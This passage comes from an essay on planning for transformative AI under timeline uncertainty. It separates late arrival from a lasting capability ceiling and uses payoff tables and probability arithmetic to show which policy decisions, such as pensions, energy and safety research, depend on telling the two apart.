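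Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations for later work and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In what appears to be his LessWrong reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. Häggström finds the paper uncharacteristic of Bostrom, but Bostrom's 2003 paper had already concluded that someone who counts only existing people should care about speed as well as safety, because those people need to live long enough to benefit.

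The person-affecting view doesn't always favour a launch, either. The 97 per cent figure rests on the assumption that a 1,400-year life is 35 times as good as a 40-year one. When Bostrom assumes instead that each extra year is worth less than the last, the best delays get longer. In another economic model, Growiec and Prettner find that a representative person would spend heavily on reducing the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody ever developed transformative AI. A person with that preference would welcome a lasting ceiling, since late arrival would only postpone the danger.

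## Which decisions depend on telling the two apart?

Planners can treat paths B and C as one branch for any decision whose effects end before the paths separate in 2045, such as a council's purchase of three-year chatbot licences.

The difference matters for decisions that pay off mostly after the paths separate and that people can't cheaply change before then.

### How long decisions last

The dates in this table are rough, and all the decisions are made around 2030.

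| Decision | When most of the payoff comes | Cost of changing course | Is one merged branch enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot licences for council staff | Within 3 years | Low | Yes |
| A retraining scheme for accountants | Within 5 years | Low | Yes |
| Chips for a data centre | Within about 5 years | Moderate | Yes |
| Training a hospital consultant | 2045 to 2079 | Moderate | Mostly |
| A power station built for AI | 2040 to 2100 | High | No |
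| A new field of safety research | From about 2040 | High, because the people leave | No |
| A treaty on superintelligence | From the 2040s, if at all | High | No |
| The way a state pays for pensions | From about 2070 | Very high | No |

A decision can have effects for decades without depending on whether the world is on path B or path C. Someone who starts medical school at 18 in 2030 might become a consultant around 2045 and retire in 2079. The hospital needs her for her whole career on path C and for at least the ten years before the threshold on path B, so it should train her either way.

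Pension decisions are harder. Many countries fund state pensions from the contributions of current workers. On path C, these pensions face the problem they already have, an ageing population. On path B, labour's share of income could shrink towards zero after 2055, and pensions funded by taxing wages would then lose their tax base while the owners of capital got rich. A worker aged 25 in 2030 turns 67 in 2072, seventeen years after the threshold. The state could protect her by building up a public fund that owns shares, but the generation that builds it would bear the heavy burden of saving for itself while still paying its parents' pensions, to insure against something that may never happen.

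A mistake about power stations would probably cost less, because people can use spare electricity for cars and heating. Epoch AI estimates that training and experiments take about two-thirds of AI's electricity. During a stall, companies have little reason to train ever larger models, so this demand falls. It comes back after 2045 on path B but not on path C.

### Work that takes years to pay off

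Ord's essay for Forethought gives detailed advice on planning for AI when nobody knows when it will arrive. He lists work that can pay off well but only after years, such as founding a research field, building a movement, writing a book or rising through a government department. Most of this work achieves less than quicker options over three years, but its effects can grow enormously over ten or twenty. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages donations to effective charities and now has more than 10,000 members. When Allan Dafoe told Ord about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord didn't know what he meant, and hundreds of people now work in that field.

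These examples worked, but most attempts to found a field or a movement presumably don't, so the typical payoff is smaller. Ord's arithmetic doesn't depend on spectacular successes, though. He reckons a book takes about five years to have a real effect and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI arriving first.

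Ord discounts the value of work only for the chance that AI comes too soon. Work that is useful only if transformative AI arrives also loses value if AI arrives very late or never. Ord gives about a 10 per cent chance that it won't arrive by 2126. By his estimates, a book about surviving the arrival of transformative AI has a 20 per cent chance of coming too late and a further 10 per cent chance of serving no practical purpose, so it would keep 70 per cent of its value. A movement that raises money for poor countries loses nothing under a lasting capability ceiling, because poor people will still need the money.

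*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives his view that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value, which hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of another project.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of this but thinks that most people should focus on early arrival anyway. Rob Wiblin reads out Greenblatt's reasons in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, his interview with Ord for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Greenblatt argues that early arrival is riskier and more neglected, that people can plan for it more concretely, and that work aimed at it transfers well to later arrival. He also gives a 50 per cent chance of fully automated AI research within five years, so he thinks late arrival is less likely than Ord does.

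Ord accepts nearly all of these points but says they don't apply to everyone. A theorist who plans for the distant future may drift into unproductive ideas, but a civil servant with a 50% chance of reaching a senior AI post by 2035 has concrete things to do next week.

Greenblatt's point about transfer is stronger for a ceiling than for late arrival. If AI stops improving for good near its present level, research on how today's systems fail will stay useful for as long as people use them. If advanced AI arrives late, that research may stop being useful after the breakthrough.

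Slow work can also change which choices are available later. If governments eventually want a treaty to delay superintelligence, they will need diplomatic groundwork and some reason to think that waiting will bring a safer system. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is working on an approach to alignment that might offer stronger guarantees. Ord argues that if nobody does such work beforehand, leaders may believe they must either accept the risks of superintelligence or give up its benefits forever, and may then refuse to delay. Working out how to verify a treaty also takes time. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were scrapping bombers, and somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them.

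Ord compares the planner's position to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. A lasting ceiling would correspond to an extinct volcano, in which case the town should have spent the money on something else, such as a school.

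He thinks governments should have policies for every possible arrival date, but individuals can specialise as long as somebody is working on each.

### A different world when AI arrives

A plan for late arrival also has to work in a world that planners can't foresee. If transformative AI came in 2028, Ord expects that the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as now. By 2035, all of these could have changed. A burst bubble might have wiped out the companies that moved first. Export controls might have helped China, which would have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry. China might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips. Double-digit unemployment might have made slowing AI a popular policy. Ord also thinks that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to replace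 companies at the frontier.

His example is only nine years away, while Path B crosses the threshold in 2055, 29 years after 2026. In 1997, 29 years before 2026, IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten the world chess champion and Google did not exist.

Ord advises being more open to ideas that wouldn't work today and less keen on plans that depend on present details. For instance, a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be very important if it were ten years away. He also advises against compromising one's values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments.

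A world under a capability ceiling would change as much as one where AI arrives late, including in who is president and who makes chips. But a ceiling creates no single moment when a plan must work. People can therefore adjust their plans as they go, whereas those preparing for late arrival may get only one attempt.

One change Ord fears is that people who warned about AI will have lost their influence. If a named year passes without incident, the public may dismiss everyone associated with it. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people have heard of the scenario *AI 2027* and many outlets reported it as a precise prediction. He therefore advises against saying things now that will look discredited if AI takes longer.

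On path B, officials might have stopped listening to warnings by 2044, just before progress resumed. On path C, they would have been right to stop, but they couldn't have known which path they were on. People who give warnings can protect their credibility a little by stating a range of dates and the probability they assign to transformative AI never arriving.

### An example with invented payoffs

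Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One is long-lived safety research to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. The other helps hospitals and small firms adopt existing AI, and strengthens their defences against attacks that use it.

| Programme | Payoff under late arrival | Payoff under a lasting ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 10 | 0 |
| Adoption and resilience | 2 | 6 |

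I made these numbers up. Work on adoption and resilience is less valuable under late arrival than under a lasting ceiling because a new kind of AI eventually makes much of it obsolete.

Let *q* be the share of late arrival in the merged branch, with a lasting ceiling making up the rest. Research is then worth 10*q* on average, and adoption is worth 2*q* + 6(1 − *q*), or 6 − 4*q*. Research wins when

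10q > 6 − 4q,

which means when *q* is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

The forecasting example assumes a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI never arrives, and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all. From these assumptions we can calculate *q* for each year that passes without transformative AI.

| Year, with no arrival so far | Share of late arrival | Research | Adoption and resilience |
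|---|---|---|---|
| 2046 | 69% | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 2050 | 67% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 2074 | 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2084 | 43% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2100 | 32% | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The ranking reverses around 2084. Until then, a government that knows it is in the merged branch, but not which of the two scenarios it faces, should fund research, even though research is worthless in a third of the cases in 2050 and half of them in 2074.

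Merging the two scenarios into one branch can still mislead officials. An official who in 2050 takes "plateau" to mean a ceiling will choose adoption and get 3.3 on average instead of 6.7. With these payoffs, an official who wrongly assumes that AI is certain to come late loses nothing until 2084, because that assumption still leads to the better choice.

The date of the flip depends heavily on the inputs.

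| Change to the example | Research wins if late arrival is more than | Ranking flips around |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 43% | 2084 |
| Research pays 20 under late arrival | 25% | 2112 |
| Research pays 5 under late arrival | 67% | 2050 |
| Adoption pays 10 under a ceiling | 56% | 2066 |
| The never-probability starts at 10% | 43% | 2112 |
| The never-probability starts at 40% | 43% | 2050 |
| Research also pays 7 under a ceiling | Any share | No flip |

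The row in which research has a payoff of 5 is quite plausible. If the breakthrough has an even chance of coming from a new kind of system and making the old research useless, the expected payoff of research drops from 10 to 5.

In the last row, the research also makes existing AI agents safer, so it is useful even if nothing better ever arrives. It is a better choice than adoption under both late arrival and a ceiling, so telling the two apart doesn't help with this decision. The same is true whenever one option is best in both scenarios, however else they differ. A planner can check this before arguing about probabilities by working out the best choice in each scenario.

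Governments rarely give all their money to one programme, and the first researchers they hire usually achieve more than the last. Suppose each payoff grows with the square root of the programme's share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money produces half the full payoff. With the original payoffs, the best share for research is 80 per cent in 2050, 61 per cent in 2074, 50 per cent in 2084 and 32 per cent in 2100. The best allocation now shifts slowly instead of flipping, and a small error in *q* does little harm.

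### Signs that a stall will end, or won't

A sign's strength is how many times as likely it would be under a ceiling as under late arrival. In the example, the odds in 2050 are two to one in favour of late arrival, and research is the better choice until they fall to three to four. A sign would therefore have to be at least 2.7 times as likely under a ceiling to change the decision. By 2074, a factor of 1.3 would be enough.

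**Research funding.** A collapse in funding is at most weak evidence for a ceiling, since funding fell sharply in both AI winters and progress later resumed. But funding determines how much to learn from a lack of progress. If the chance of a breakthrough each year is proportional to the effort people put in, twenty years at a quarter of the effort count as only five years at full effort. In the example, twenty fully funded years without transformative AI raise the probability that it never arrives from 20 to 31 per cent, while twenty years at a quarter of the effort raise it to only 22 per cent. A stall while companies and governments spend heavily is therefore much stronger evidence against late arrival than a stall after spending has collapsed.

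If only language models stopped improving, that would be weak evidence of a ceiling, because many critics already expect it and think another method would do better. It would be stronger evidence if several unlike methods failed at about the same level. Suppose three methods are tried, and each is certain to fail under a ceiling but has an even chance of failing under late arrival. If the results are independent, all three failing is eight times as likely under a ceiling as under late arrival, which is enough to change the decision in 2050. But the methods might share chips, training data and staff. If they always succeed or fail together, the factor is only two, which isn't enough.

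**A technical limit.** Ord suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI may still need a very original idea, of the kind the whole field has about once a decade. His examples are connectionism (building intelligence from many simple connected units) and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, if scaling fails to produce extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s, that might be a sign that more such breakthroughs are needed.

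That would suggest delay much more strongly than a ceiling. If these ideas arrive at random, once every ten years on average, and one is missing, the chance that it takes more than twenty years to arrive is 14 per cent. If three are missing, the chance that they take more than twenty years is 68 per cent, but the chance that they take more than a century is only 0.3 per cent. A technical ceiling requires either that a great many ideas are missing or that researchers have stopped finding them.

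If the limit is economic, meaning the next step is technically possible but too expensive, the useful evidence is its price. A falling price is good evidence for delay, because somebody will eventually pay. A price that stays flat for twenty years would be moderate evidence for a ceiling, roughly as with supersonic airliners, though a rich government could still pay.

A legal limit on AI capability is easy to see, but how long it will last is hard to predict. Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which stays until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. A pause clearly suggests delay. A moratorium could lead to either delay or a lasting ceiling, since it might provoke a backlash and leave many developers just below the limit, or it might become normal and grow easier to maintain.

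Laws may matter less than what researchers think of the work. Ord notes that most scientists who could try to clone a human don't want to, so nobody has to monitor every laboratory to stop them. If AI researchers came to feel the same about superintelligence, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting ceiling than any law. The comparison is imperfect because cloning a person offers little profit. Moral norms also didn't stop He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

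Legal limits also complicate the use of forecasts. Ord complains that many forecasters predict when people *could* build transformative AI, and would not consider their forecasts wrong if a moratorium delayed it. A government deciding whether to fund slow research needs to know when the systems *will* exist, because the research has until then to succeed.

Expert opinion on AI can reverse within a few months, so it is almost no guide to the next fifty years. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin recorded a video on why so many experts had moved their AGI dates later, but opinion was already swinging back by the time he published it.

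### Ways to write the branch

A scenario set could handle late arrival and a lasting ceiling in several ways, each with a cost.

| Way to build the set | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two branches, one for late arrival and one for a ceiling | Makes planners test both worlds | Takes a place from another scenario, and tells the same story twice up to the horizon |
| One stall branch with a stated chance of reopening | Keeps the question open in a few sentences | Somebody has to choose a number and defend it |
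| A longer horizon | Shows the paths separating | Every branch needs decades of extra story, most of it guesswork |

Separating late arrival from a lasting ceiling mostly requires more patience from the reader. The Government Office for Science now uses six uncertainties, and two extremes for each would give 64 combinations. Half of those have low capability, and splitting them by whether the stall ends would add only 32 more. Fitting the extra scenario into the final five is harder. It is worth including for people whose best choice depends on whether the stall ends, such as those who plan pensions or research.

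Adding the chance of a late arrival to a scenario note takes little work. With the numbers from the example, the note might read: "If transformative AI has not arrived by 2046, assume about a one in six chance that it arrives in the following ten years, and about three in ten that it never does." The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods, so it would have to change its rules or leave out the figures and list the signs to watch for. It already says that the real future could pass from one scenario into another, so "Slow Burn" could name "Take-Off" as one of the scenarios that might follow it in the 2040s. If a note does give a number, however, readers may trust it too much or go on using it after the evidence has changed.

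A longer horizon is the option that takes the most work because it applies to the fast branches too. A set that ran to 2060 would have to describe the world 27 years after path A crossed the threshold, and nobody can do that with any confidence. Extending only the stall branch, for a department that needs it, avoids that problem, though no horizon is long enough to show that a stall is permanent.

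For a general set of scenarios, a single stall branch with some chance that progress resumes seems the best compromise. It works only if planners also decide in advance how they will respond to signs of renewed progress, and allow for how long the response will take. Suppose a research field needs ten years to grow, as AI governance did. A government on path B that closed its safety programme in 2035 and reopened it when progress resumed in 2045 would have a working field again in 2055, the year AI crosses the threshold. If the government took two years to notice that progress had resumed, the field would be ready two years too late. Keeping a small group of researchers employed through the stall would shorten the rebuilding, and on path C the only cost would be their salaries.
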